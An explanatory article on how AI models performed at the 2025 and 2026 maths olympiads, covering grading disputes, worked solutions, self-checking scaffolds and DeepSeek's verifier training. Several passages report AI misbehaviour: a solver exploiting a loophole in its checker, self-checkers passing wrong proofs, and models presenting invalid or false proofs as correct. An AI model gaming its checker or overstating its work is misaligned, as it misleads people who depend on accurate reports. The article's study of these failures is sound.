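Both companies withheld most of what another laboratory would need to reproduce the result. They did not disclose their prompts, the size of their models, the number of attempts run in parallel or the cost of the computing. The largest omission is how they decided which of their models' practice proofs to reward during training. The most likely grader is a second language model, since such graders had improved a great deal by the summer.

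### Two routes through problem 1

Both companies published their proofs. In Problem 1, a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a whole number n of at least 3, n different lines together pass through all the points in the triangle formed by points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

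The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever n is. The most natural proof shrinks the triangle step by step:

1. Each side of the triangle contains n points, so there are 3n − 3 points on its edge. A line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them. If none of the n lines ran along a side, they would meet at most 2n edge points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. So at least one line runs along a side, and such a line is not sunny.
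2. Remove this line and the points on it. The remaining points form a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and just as many sunny lines as before. Repeating this leads to n = 3, with six points and three lines.
3. Exactly two sunny lines are impossible here. The third line would be parallel to one of the sides. If it does not run along that side, the three points on the side are still uncovered, and a sunny line can pass through only one of them. If it does run along the side, three points remain elsewhere, and the line through any two of them is not sunny. Either way, two sunny lines cover at most two of three points.
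4. The other numbers all work for n = 3. For three sunny lines, join (1, 1) to (2, 2), (1, 2) to (3, 1), and (1, 3) to (2, 1). Adding the long sides back one at a time extends each example to larger triangles without changing the number of sunny lines.

Several readers compared the two models' proofs in the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. OpenAI's model took this natural route, which one reader had also used and would expect from most people. Google's model first proved a less obvious, more general lemma, which made the case of two sunny lines neater to prove. The same reader briefly wondered whether Google's training data had included an equivalent problem, but had no evidence that it had.

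Google's and OpenAI's solutions differed more in their writing than in their mathematics. Google's are in polished English with typeset formulas, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that graders found most of them easy to follow. OpenAI's are terse, often ungrammatical and full of the model's short remarks to itself. Wei called the style "a little atrocious". The team could have had ChatGPT rewrite the proofs, but published the model's original output for transparency.

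### Who marked the proofs

Marking at the IMO involves more than deciding whether a proof is convincing. Evan Chen, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, writes that coordinators have to write the marking scheme before they see any scripts, so they first solve the problem themselves and then work out which other solutions are possible. In his case, the first draft of the scheme took nearly a whole day. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that coordinators confer so that they treat similar scripts alike.

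Google wrote that its answers had been "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators" under the criteria for students. In the company's announcement, Dolinar confirmed the 35 points. However, according to a note at the end, the IMO's review did not cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods or the amount of computing power used.

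OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists from outside the company to grade the proofs. Each medallist graded every proof independently, and they settled the scores by unanimous agreement. Their verdict carries less weight than the IMO coordinators' verdicts, because OpenAI chose and hired them and the official marking schemes are confidential.

Some graders who marked the students' scripts objected even to Google's wording. One wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is very different from submitting work through channels that everyone responsible for the marking has endorsed. The same grader reported that employees of an AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes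 similar scenes at the closing party. Neither account names the company, so they do not show that Google's proofs were marked this way.

Losing one point on any problem would have turned either gold into a silver. But complete proofs leave much less room for disagreement than partial ones, and anyone can read these. The reader who checked both models' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought all six proofs would most likely earn full marks, even though OpenAI's proof for problem 4 has long, repetitive passages. Epoch AI also accepts that both models solved the same five problems. The scores are therefore more secure than their official or unofficial status suggests.

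### The dispute over timing

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, within an hour of the students receiving their medals, according to *IMO 2025*. The grader who wrote it thought the students deserved the attention to themselves for much longer, and blamed the announcement for other companies' rush to publish. A coordinator for problem 6 reported that the Jury and coordinators generally felt OpenAI had been rude.

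The companies that cooperated with the IMO had agreed to delay announcing their results. Harmonic, a start-up that had also entered a system, said that the IMO Board had asked the companies to wait until 28 July. Google published its results on Monday 21 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the Board's original request and had since received permission to publish.

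Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to a member of the IMO Board before publishing and had waited until after the award ceremony, as that person asked. He wrote that nobody had requested a later date. He also said that OpenAI was not among the cooperating companies because it had declined the IMO's invitation, about two months before the contest, to take part in a formal version in Lean. OpenAI was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said the IMO never offered it an ordinary-language version.

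These accounts can both be true. OpenAI had not joined the arrangement, so it may not have known about the later date, and it followed the request it did receive. But it could have asked the organisers what the other companies had agreed to. The dispute is about courtesy to the students and doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy and later a Fields Medal, raised a more substantial problem on Mastodon. He argued that an AI's capability varies enormously with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results, so it is not a single quantity. He imagined a team leader who changes the rules of the olympiad for a team of six students. With enough changes, he wrote, students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold.

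The table applies his list to both entries.

| Change to the rules | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Several days per problem | no, 4.5 hours per session | no, 4.5 hours per session |
| Someone rewrites the problems in an easier format | no | no |
| Calculators, proof checkers, books or the internet | no tools or internet, but a collection of solutions | no |
| Students work on a problem together | yes, parallel thinking | yes, a multi-agent method |
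| The leader gives hints | general hints in the instructions | none reported, prompt unpublished |
| The leader submits only the best of several solutions | selection method unpublished | selection method unpublished |
| The team withdraws silently if it fails | possible | possible |

Both entries clearly satisfy the first two conditions, which Google's 2024 system had not. But the time limit means less for a machine than for a student. Tao compared extra computing power to a device that gives students months to work while four and a half hours pass in the exam hall. Nobody can tell how much work went into each proof without knowing how many copies of a model ran at once.

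Selecting the best of several attempts can raise a score substantially. Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of proving any given problem on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per problem, the chance of solving all five problems in a set of five is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. With six attempts per problem and a judge who always recognises a correct proof, the chance of solving each one rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and the chance of solving all five rises to 53%.

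Real attempts are not independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, so the benefit would usually be smaller. It also matters who chooses the best proof. If people do, they deserve part of the credit, but if the model does, as Scientific American describes, it has to recognise a correct proof, which the models of March 2025 were bad at. In a discussion with Rute on the Lean forum, one participant proposed letting an AI make many attempts but requiring it to choose which ones to submit, within a length that a human marker could reasonably read. The coordinators who marked that year's students would mark the submissions.

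A student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero, but there were no formal rules for AI participation, and a company with a poor result could say nothing. Two gold scores from an unknown number of attempts are therefore weaker evidence about AI companies in general than two from a published list of entrants.

Tao said that his remarks were not about any particular result and that he would not comment on self-reported scores whose methods had not been disclosed in advance. His argument undermines close comparisons of the two models with each other or with a student who scored 35 points. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that language models could now write correct proofs of new olympiad problems within a few hours, because none of the help that the companies have disclosed could have supplied the proofs.

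### The formal systems of the same month

Lean systems also improved in 2025. Harmonic announced on 28 July that its system, Aristotle, had solved five of the six problems, which also corresponds to 35 points. The Chinese company ByteDance reported 30 points for Seed-Prover, enough for silver. By the deadline, Seed-Prover had completed four proofs and earned partial credit on another problem. It finished a fifth proof later.

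Aristotle and Seed-Prover both combine informal reasoning with formal proof in Lean. Aristotle's language model reasons informally, breaks an argument into lemmas and translates them into Lean, where a search program tries to prove them. Seed-Prover also uses lemmas, writing a proof, revising it in response to Lean's error messages and keeping any lemma that Lean has accepted for later attempts. Each system relies on a separate engine for geometry, as Google DeepMind's did in 2024.

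Seed-Prover and Aristotle worked under conditions closer to AlphaProof's than to the students'. Both start from a formal statement, so someone has to translate the problem first. Seed-Prover took three days to reach its 30 points, and it is unclear how long Aristotle took. However, their Lean proofs don't need a panel of graders.

Seed-Prover's score would have won gold in 2024, when the cutoff was 29, and it is two points higher than the combined score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 that year. However, the exams differ too much from year to year for this to show progress. Comparing systems on the same six problems from 2025 is more informative. The language models matched the best formal system without a translator or a proof checker, and no system of either kind solved problem 6.

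## How much of the 2025 result was new

Both gold-medal models solved the same five problems and missed the same one. Writing for Epoch AI in August 2025, Greg Burnham argued that this revealed little about how capable they were, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. He attributed this to bad luck in the choice of problems. In his Epoch AI preview of the contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, he had distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would teach people something.

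### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

The table gives Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for the 2025 paper, with Burnham's view of what each problem demands.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | a single insight |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | a long grind |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | the obvious approach |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | case-by-case analysis |
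| 5 | algebra | 15 | the obvious approach |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In Chen's ratings of the papers since 2000, only 2001 also had at least five problems at 25 or below, and only 2007 and 2020 had a problem at 50.

A paper like this distinguishes poorly between strong systems. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system solves every problem up to a certain difficulty rating and none above it. It would score as follows on the last two papers.

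| Highest rating it can solve | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 28 |
| 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 42 | 42 |

At the 2025 IMO, a system that could barely solve a medium problem would get the same 35 points as one that could solve nearly every IMO problem since 2000. The score therefore places the two models somewhere in the very wide range between "medium" and "brutal".

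AI systems had already reached the lower part of that range. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025, Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Burnham had hoped to find out whether language models could match AlphaProof, but no problem on the 2025 exam was rated close to 40. The exam also could not show whether Harmonic's Lean system, which solved the same five problems, was better than AlphaProof.

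### Problem 3: substituting primes

Problem 3 has the highest rating of the five that the models solved. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers. Such a function is "bonza" if, for all a and b,

```
f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)
```

The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. Because the condition holds for all a and b, the solver can choose whichever values give the most information. The solution by Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, runs as follows, with a few details filled in:

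1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it divides nⁿ. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
2. Suppose that f(q) is greater than 1 for some prime q, and set a = q and b = n. By a theorem of Fermat's, n^q leaves the same remainder as n on division by q. Since f(q) is a power of q, f(n)^f(q) likewise leaves the same remainder as f(n). So q divides n − f(n). If this happened for infinitely many primes q, n − f(n) would have to be zero. Either f(n) = n for every n, then, or f(q) = 1 for all but finitely many primes.
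3. In the second case, take any odd prime p. Choose a large prime q for which f(q) = 1 and q − 1 is not a multiple of p. Setting a = p and b = q shows that f(p) divides q^p − 1. That number leaves the same remainder as q − 1 on division by p, so it is not a multiple of p. Therefore f(p) = 1.
4. Now set a = n and let b be any odd prime p. Since f(p) = 1, f(n) divides pⁿ − 1, which is not a multiple of p. No odd prime divides f(n), so f(n) is a power of 2.
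5. Finally, set b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is exactly four times the largest one that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.

The constant can't be smaller than 4. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4 and 2 for every other even n. This function is bonza, and f(4) is four times 4.

Every step except the last example consists of choosing values and reading off the result, and primes are the natural values to try in a question about divisibility. According to Burnham, both models' proofs follow this path with minor variations. He found problem 1 more interesting, although it is the easiest for people. Chen reduces it to the case of three lines with one sentence about deleting a line along the side of the triangle, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspects that they lack the spatial intuition to see that a smaller triangle remains, and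 that long thinking let them work around this.

### Problem 6: 4,048 or 2,112

Problem 6 is easy to state. Matilda has a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 unit squares and covers parts of it with rectangular tiles, which may differ in size but may not overlap. She must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

Here are two layouts for a 4 by 4 grid, where each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square. The first takes the obvious approach of leaving the diagonal uncovered, and the second is better.

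```
. A A A        A . B B
B . C C        A C C .
D D . E        . C C D
F F F .        E E . D

6 tiles        5 tiles
```

In the diagonal layout, every row needs a tile on each side of its gap, except the first and last rows, which need only one. This makes 4,048 tiles for Matilda's grid, but the right answer is 2,112. Since 2,025 is 45², a larger version of the second pattern achieves this total, with 1,936 squares of side 45 in the interior and 176 thinner rectangles around the edge. Chen notes that the pattern appears on the floor of the Sunshine Coast airport, the closest airport to the exam.

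By Chen's general formula, the diagonal layout is the best possible for grids of side 1, 2 and 3, but not for side 4. A solver who extrapolates from a few small grids will therefore arrive confidently at the wrong answer, 4,048. Models had lost points on the USAMO for the same habit of extrapolating from small cases.

A solver who finds the better layout still has to prove that no other layout uses fewer tiles. The usual approach is to list the gaps' column numbers from top to bottom, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 for the better layout. Let r be the length of the longest rising sequence left after crossing out some of the numbers, and s the length of the longest falling one. Both layouts above use n + r + s − 3 tiles, where n is the side length of the grid. The diagonal has r = 4 and s = 1, and the better layout has r = 2 and s = 2.

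By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, r times s is at least n, so r + s is at least 2√n, or 90 for Matilda's grid. If no layout can use fewer tiles than the formula gives, the minimum is 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112. Proving that no layout can use fewer is the difficult part, because the tiles can fit around the gaps in an enormous number of ways.

*Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) describes finding the right construction, struggling to prove it optimal, and completing the proof with the help of a forum post. In February 2026 a member of the Lean users' forum posted a Lean proof of about 4,700 lines, which they believed was the first complete one.

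### How public models did on the same paper

MathArena, which had also run the USAMO test in March, gave the six problems to models that anyone could use. It helped the models more than it had in March. For each attempt, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. Each model made four attempts per problem. Of the six models, only GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, came out after the contest.

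| Model | Total, of 42 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

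None of the models reached the 19 points needed for bronze. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any explanation. A judge who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have dropped below 10% without the selection tournament.

Burnham thought the results were fairly good. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one attempt and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. The graders thought fixing fairly minor logical errors on those two problems could bring large improvements. On problem 6 the graders offered a point for a construction with 2,112 tiles, but no model earned it.

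But the table also shows a weakness in his argument, which measures novelty by how hard people find a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5 points on the problem rated 25 and 1 point on the problem rated 5. No model made real progress on problem 2, rated 20. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved that problem, so solving it was not new for AI as a whole, but no public language model had come close to a complete prose proof. For those models, at least two of the five problems were harder than their ratings imply.

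### Huang and Yang's loop

In July 2025 two researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve all five problems without any further training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the model inside a scaffold, a program that makes it check and correct its own work:

1. The model writes a solution. The instructions tell it that a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should present a partial result if it has no complete proof.
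2. It reviews and improves the draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per request and nearly always used them all in the first step, so this step gives it a second budget.
3. A fresh request to the same model asks it to act as a checker. It goes through the proof line by line and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. It must not repair anything.
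4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the proof and sends it back to the checker. The program accepts a proof that passes the check five times and gives up on one that keeps failing.

The program repeats the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, until a run succeeds. In the first version, Huang and Yang gave the model hints to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They later obtained proofs of both without hints, using more computation, and by October they also had five solutions each from Grok 4 and GPT-5.

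None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4,048, and its attempted proof that this was the minimum relied on the claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the gaps in its rows. Tile C in the better layout above is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third.

This result seems to support Burnham strongly, because if a public model needs only a better routine to reach 35 points, the private models may have had little that was new. Burnham cited the claim himself but warned that nobody had verified it independently. The result also isn't equivalent to a single submission, since Huang and Yang could keep running the program until it produced a correct proof.

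Independent tests produced mixed results. The MathArena team ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd.

Huang and Yang's code did much worse on Google DeepMind's test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes the test, a set of 30 advanced proof problems in the style of five IMO exams. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of them for the set, and the rest are reworded problems from the 2024 IMO and unaltered problems from the 2025 USAMO. The team ran the code up to 100 times in parallel on each problem, and experts graded the results.

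| System | All 30 problems | The 18 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the loop | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Deep Think, version released in August | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Deep Think, gold-medal version | 65.7% | 61.1% |

The loop gained 2 points out of 126 on the new problems, but it raised the score on an easier set from 55.2% to 69.5%. This pattern fits Burnham's view that most of the 2025 olympiad problems were accessible. It also means that the loop did not give Gemini 2.5 Pro the general ability of the gold-medal model.

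The weak point was the checker. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that for 28 of the 30 problems, the checker gave a proof full marks five times in a row, though most of those proofs were completely wrong. The loop revises a proof until the checker finds no more errors. Because the checker is the same model as the solver, it may accept a proof whose flaw is still there but has become hard to see. Dang and colleagues also found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the checker's instructions.

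Another program gives a doubtful step in a proof to fresh copies of the model as a separate problem. Some copies try to prove the step and others try to disprove it, without seeing the argument that made it look plausible. Using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's loop in expert grading, at about a tenth of the cost.

### Reliability or new ability?

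Burnham did credit the gold-medal models with one real advance, reliability. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and its solutions to five problems were complete. The models available at the time of the March USAMO had almost never produced a complete proof. No program can check a prose proof. Burnham thought this reliability could matter well beyond mathematics, in any work that is hard to verify automatically but that experts can recognise as good.

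Reliability and ability are harder to separate than his argument suggests, because proofs are long. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 40% of such proofs without a mistake. At 99.5% per step, it will complete 86%. The more reliable model can solve problems that the other usually can't, even if it has no additional mathematical ideas.

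The best evidence that the models had gained more than this comes from Google DeepMind's benchmark. On the 18 new problems, the gold-medal version of Deep Think earned the equivalent of 26 points per olympiad paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 7. On the reworded 2024 paper, Deep Think got 32 points out of 42, more than the combined score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on the original. At least 11 of those points must have come from the three problems that Chen rates 35 to 45. These results provide the comparison that Burnham found missing from the 2025 contest, and they favour the language model.

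Both numbers may be somewhat too high. Google wrote the benchmark, used it while developing the model and chose what to publish. The 2024 problems had been public for a year, and the developers had given the model a collection of solutions that may have included solutions to those problems. Rewording the problems makes memorised solutions less useful, but the ideas in them still apply. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 3 points on the same reworded paper, so having seen old problems is not enough to explain the difference.

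The experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model from before the contest, made up much of the difference on the same 30 problems once it had a better way to test its own steps. Dang and colleagues knew the benchmark when they designed their program, which may have helped. Even so, the model must already have been able to find many of the necessary ideas, but it lacked a way to tell which were sound.

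The two readings therefore answer different questions. Burnham is right that the olympiad gave no sign that the upper limit of the models' ability had risen. Six problems are too few to show that in any case, and *Beyond Benchmarks* treats proof contests of this size as useful for following the whole field but not for ranking models. But "we didn't learn much" understates the result, because before July 2025 nobody outside the laboratories had seen a language model write five correct olympiad proofs in a row.

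That reliability could also help train other models. In a comment on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025), Vladimir Nesov predicted that a model able to write good proofs automatically, even slowly and at great expense, could within months produce the training data to teach ordinary reasoning models what a proof is.

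## August 2025 to December 2026: full marks and research problems

OpenAI and Google kept secret how their gold-medal models had learned to write proofs. Four months later, DeepSeek published a detailed method for training a model to write proofs, and a model that anyone could download. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this model solved the same five problems from the 2025 IMO as the OpenAI and Google models and missed the same one. By July 2026, AI systems were earning full marks on a new IMO exam, and mathematicians were using them on unsolved problems.

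### Training a checker

DeepSeek rejected model-based judges when it trained R1 because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. It used one for DeepSeekMath-V2, and much of the method is designed to prevent this.

The team collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for contest mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then marked a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The team then trained a language model, called the verifier, to imitate these marks. Given a problem and a proof but no reference solution, the verifier lists any errors it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's, so it gets 0.5 if it gives full marks to a proof that the mathematician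 marked 0.5.

A verifier can also earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly but listing errors that don't exist. The team therefore trained another checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark. With this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as marked by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

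As the model that writes the proofs improves, its errors become subtler and take experts longer to find. DeepSeek gradually automated the marking:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on a new proof.
2. For each report that claims an error, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the claim holds up.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a genuine error, it gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

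In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human markers completely. It depends on alleged errors being easier to confirm than to find. Repetition also helps, because a verifier that detects a certain flaw only one time in ten will miss it in all 64 independent reports about once in 850 cases. But repetition doesn't help if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

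The models tested on the USAMO in March 2025 nearly always presented their solutions as correct. Shao and colleagues found the same problem in their own prover. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes.

They changed this by making the assessment part of the task. The model writes a proof and then a review of it, ending with a score for itself. Leaving out a factor that only checks the format, the reward is

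```
0.76 · s  +  0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m
```

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the review. The table shows the highest reward the model can get in each case.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
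| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof always earns a higher reward than an admitted failure, so the model can't gain by giving up. Suppose the model has written a proof and estimates a probability p that it is correct, with an incorrect proof worth zero. Claiming full marks earns p on average, and claiming zero earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), so claiming full marks is better only when p is more than one half.

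Training also encourages the model to look for errors before it finishes, because fixing one raises both parts of the reward. According to Shao and colleagues, when the model can't solve a problem, it now typically points out the real flaws in its attempt. OpenAI's model had done something similar when it returned "no answer" to problem 6, though OpenAI has not explained how the model learned to do this.

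However, honesty here means agreement with the verifier, so a false claim is rewarded as much as a true one if the verifier overlooks a flaw. The risk is greater in the final system, where one model both writes and checks the proofs. The same arrangement had failed in Huang and Yang's loop, where Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly gave full marks to wrong proofs. DeepSeek had at least trained its model on expert marks. As far as anyone outside Google knows, Gemini had no such training for this purpose.

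### Gold-level scores from a public model

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reports checking each one. For each of the 64 best proofs, it selects eight reports, preferably ones that identify errors, and writes a corrected proof from each report. It repeats this up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. One problem can therefore require more than 8,000 proofs and, if every proof gets 64 reports, over half a million reports. This makes the system's 35 points on the 2025 IMO hard to compare with a student's score.

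| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Experts marked the proofs that the system ranked highest. Both olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and its Putnam score of 118 out of 120 exceeds the best student's 90. All these problems were already public, so contamination may have raised the scores. On Google DeepMind's proof benchmark, the model did better than the gold-medal version of Deep Think on the 30 easier problems and came fairly close on the 30 harder ones. DeepSeek's own experts marked the model's answers on this benchmark.

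Another of the paper's comparisons is much less convincing. On 91 problems that DeepSeek assembled, its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject. But DeepSeek marked the answers with its own verifier, and the model had been trained throughout to score well with that verifier.

Problem 6 of 2025 was still the limit of what the models could do. Two weeks after the exam, Evan Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2025), wrote in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that, as far as he knew, existing models could not even find the right arrangement of tiles, let alone prove it optimal. He was curious how they would do on problems between the five accessible ones and that one in difficulty, and the next IMO included some.

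### Full marks in Shanghai

Contestants sat the 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July. In the first problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026), Confucius repeatedly replaces pairs of numbers on a blackboard, using a rule based on greatest common divisors and least common multiples. Contestants had to prove that he always ends up with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number does not depend on his choices.

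The UK team's marks give a rough idea of which problems were hardest. The team came equal eighth, and according to the scores that the British Mathematical Olympiad published, its six members earned 125 of 126 points on problems 1, 4 and 5, but 38 of 126 on problems 2, 3 and 6. Full marks therefore required solving three problems that most of the UK team could not do. The gold cutoff was 29, down from 35 the year before.

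Two Chinese companies were the first to announce full marks. The news agency AFP reports that Celia, a system from the electronics company Huawei, and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), each scored 42 points. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the submissions.

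That is a better procedure than the 2025 one, when OpenAI hired its own graders and Google arranged its marking with the organisers. It meets some of Terence Tao's objections, but the two later announcements, as AFP reports them, don't give the amount of computing used or the number of attempts made for each answer. AFP's early report mentions no entry from Google or OpenAI, but they may still have taken part, since AFP expected other companies to announce results in the following days.

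Other people ran their own tests of models on the problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that four models had scored 42. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model was Kimi K3. AFP does not say who marked the answers.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested how cheaply an AI model could reach a gold-medal score. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 30 points. According to Plushcap's summary of the same title, two AI models marked the anonymised proofs and a third settled disagreements.

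| System | Tested by | Marked by | Score, of 42 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | Huawei | IMO organisers | 42 | – |
| dots-note-3.0 | Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers | 42 | – |
| Four models, including Kimi K3 | Deedy Das | – | 42 each | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Cline | AI models | 42 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Cline | AI models | 41 | $17.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cline | AI models | 30 | $0.12 |

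The 12-cent gold is the least certain result in the table, because it cleared the cutoff by only one point. Even with a marking scheme, AI graders in 2025 were still off by about a point on a typical proof, and a score two points lower would have earned silver. The low price is less doubtful. In 2024 AlphaProof used up to three days of computing on a problem, and two years later a complete set of proofs for a whole exam paper, most of them right, cost 12 cents.

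Independent testers found the same jump in a contest they marked more carefully. For the March 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had several AI models mark the solutions and then reviewed every one by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 98%. None of the models released before the 2025 USAMO had reached 5%.

### What a contest leaves out

On 21 July 2025, the day Google announced its gold-medal score, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto warned against reading too much into it. He called the result "obviously immensely impressive" but answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025).

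His main argument was that an IMO contestant spends an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that the same difficulties keep AI from doing autonomous research and many other jobs: working with a lot of context, planning far ahead, staying consistent, and learning without clear rewards or much training data. He added that some or all of these might be overcome soon, or might already have been.

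A contest is also easier than research because contestants know that any statement they are asked to prove is true and has a reasonably short proof. A researcher usually knows neither. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests models on false statements based on recent research papers and finds that the models frequently claim to prove them. The same models did well on research questions with a definite answer, where GPT-5.5 scored 74%. So in the spring of 2026, models that could write nearly perfect olympiad solutions still tended to present invalid proofs as correct, at least on research problems.

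Early attempts at research were consistent with Litt's caution. In 2025 the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by rewriting programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months. The system's advantage was working on dozens of problems in different areas at once.

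### From old conjectures to a Millennium problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

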